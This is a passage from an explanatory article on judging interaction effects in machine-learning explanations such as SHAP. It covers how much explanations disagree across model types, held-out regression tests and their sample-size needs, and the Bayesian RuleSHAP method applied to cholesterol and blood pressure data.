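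The overall importance of interactions also seems to vary between models. On data about a bank's marketing calls, Oh found that interactions made up 52% of the measured effects in one neural network and 79% in another, although both were 88.4% accurate. For the tree models, the share ranged from 63% to 76%, and their accuracy from 88.8% to 89.3%. Oh used only ten test cases for each model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

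*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) provides indirect evidence from a much larger comparison of SHAP values. Across 24 datasets, the SHAP values of models that made the same predictions had a rank correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. SHAP values agreed much less between tree and linear models than between models of the same type. Part of this difference is expected because a linear model without product terms cannot represent an interaction. The predictions also had to match only in their yes-or-no class, so two models could agree that a patient is at high risk while giving probabilities of 55% and 95%.

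An analyst can check an interaction by training several types of model, keeping those with nearly the same held-out log loss, and computing the interaction for the same patients in each. If it changes sign or disappears in some of the models, the data do not clearly support it. Agreement between the models is stronger evidence than a result from one model, although a problem in the data, such as a missing feature, could still affect them all.

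### Testing an interaction in the population

The analyst must first choose a scale, because an interaction in the population, like one in a model, can exist on the risk scale but not on the log-odds scale. The most direct test uses data from patients who were not included in the search for the interaction. The analyst fits a regression to these data with a product term for the chosen pair and calculates a confidence interval for that term's coefficient.

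The regression should allow the main effects to be curved. Otherwise, if age and blood pressure are correlated and the effect of age is curved, the product term may pick up part of the curve, just as x₁x₂ could stand in for x₁².

Such a test needs many patients. If half of them are under 50, the estimated effect of blood pressure in each age group has about twice the variance of the overall estimate. The difference between the two groups' estimates has about four times the variance of the overall estimate, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes about four times as many patients as detecting the main effect.

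Testing an interaction on the same patients used to find it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The Chilean study's 54 inputs form 1,431 possible pairs, and the strongest will often look convincing by chance. In *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data by integrating Bayesian regression*, Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025) give a similar warning about studies that select features with machine learning and then test them with regression on the same data.

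Their alternative, RuleSHAP, combines discovery and inference in one model. It trains a random forest and turns its paths into rules, such as "age above 50 and glucose above 7". It then fits a Bayesian regression on these rules and a linear term for each feature, shrinking coefficients towards zero unless the data support them. RuleSHAP computes Shapley values and pair interactions for many plausible sets of coefficients. This gives each person's interaction a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the model's assumptions hold.

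The forest could still produce rules that fit chance patterns in the outcomes. RuleSHAP reduces this risk by training a first forest, simulating new outcomes around its predictions, and using these simulated outcomes to train the trees that supply the rules. It also breaks each path into every possible combination of its tests. A path with three tests produces seven rules, so the regression can use a rule about age alone when an interaction is unnecessary.

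Spadaccini and colleagues used RuleSHAP to study high cholesterol and blood pressure in the HELIUS epidemiological cohort and found nonlinear interactions among features such as age, sex, ethnicity, BMI and glucose. RuleSHAP's intervals apply to its own regression, so they do not measure the uncertainty of an interaction in an existing XGBoost model. But if RuleSHAP finds a similar interaction in new patients, with an interval that excludes zero, this supports the XGBoost result.

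The new patients should also represent the population that the claim is about. The held-out people in the Chilean study came from the same survey as the training data, and Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues note that testing on them does not show how well the models would work elsewhere. Similarly, to claim that age changes the relation between blood pressure and mortality in general, an analyst would need to find the same pattern in separately recruited groups from other places or periods.
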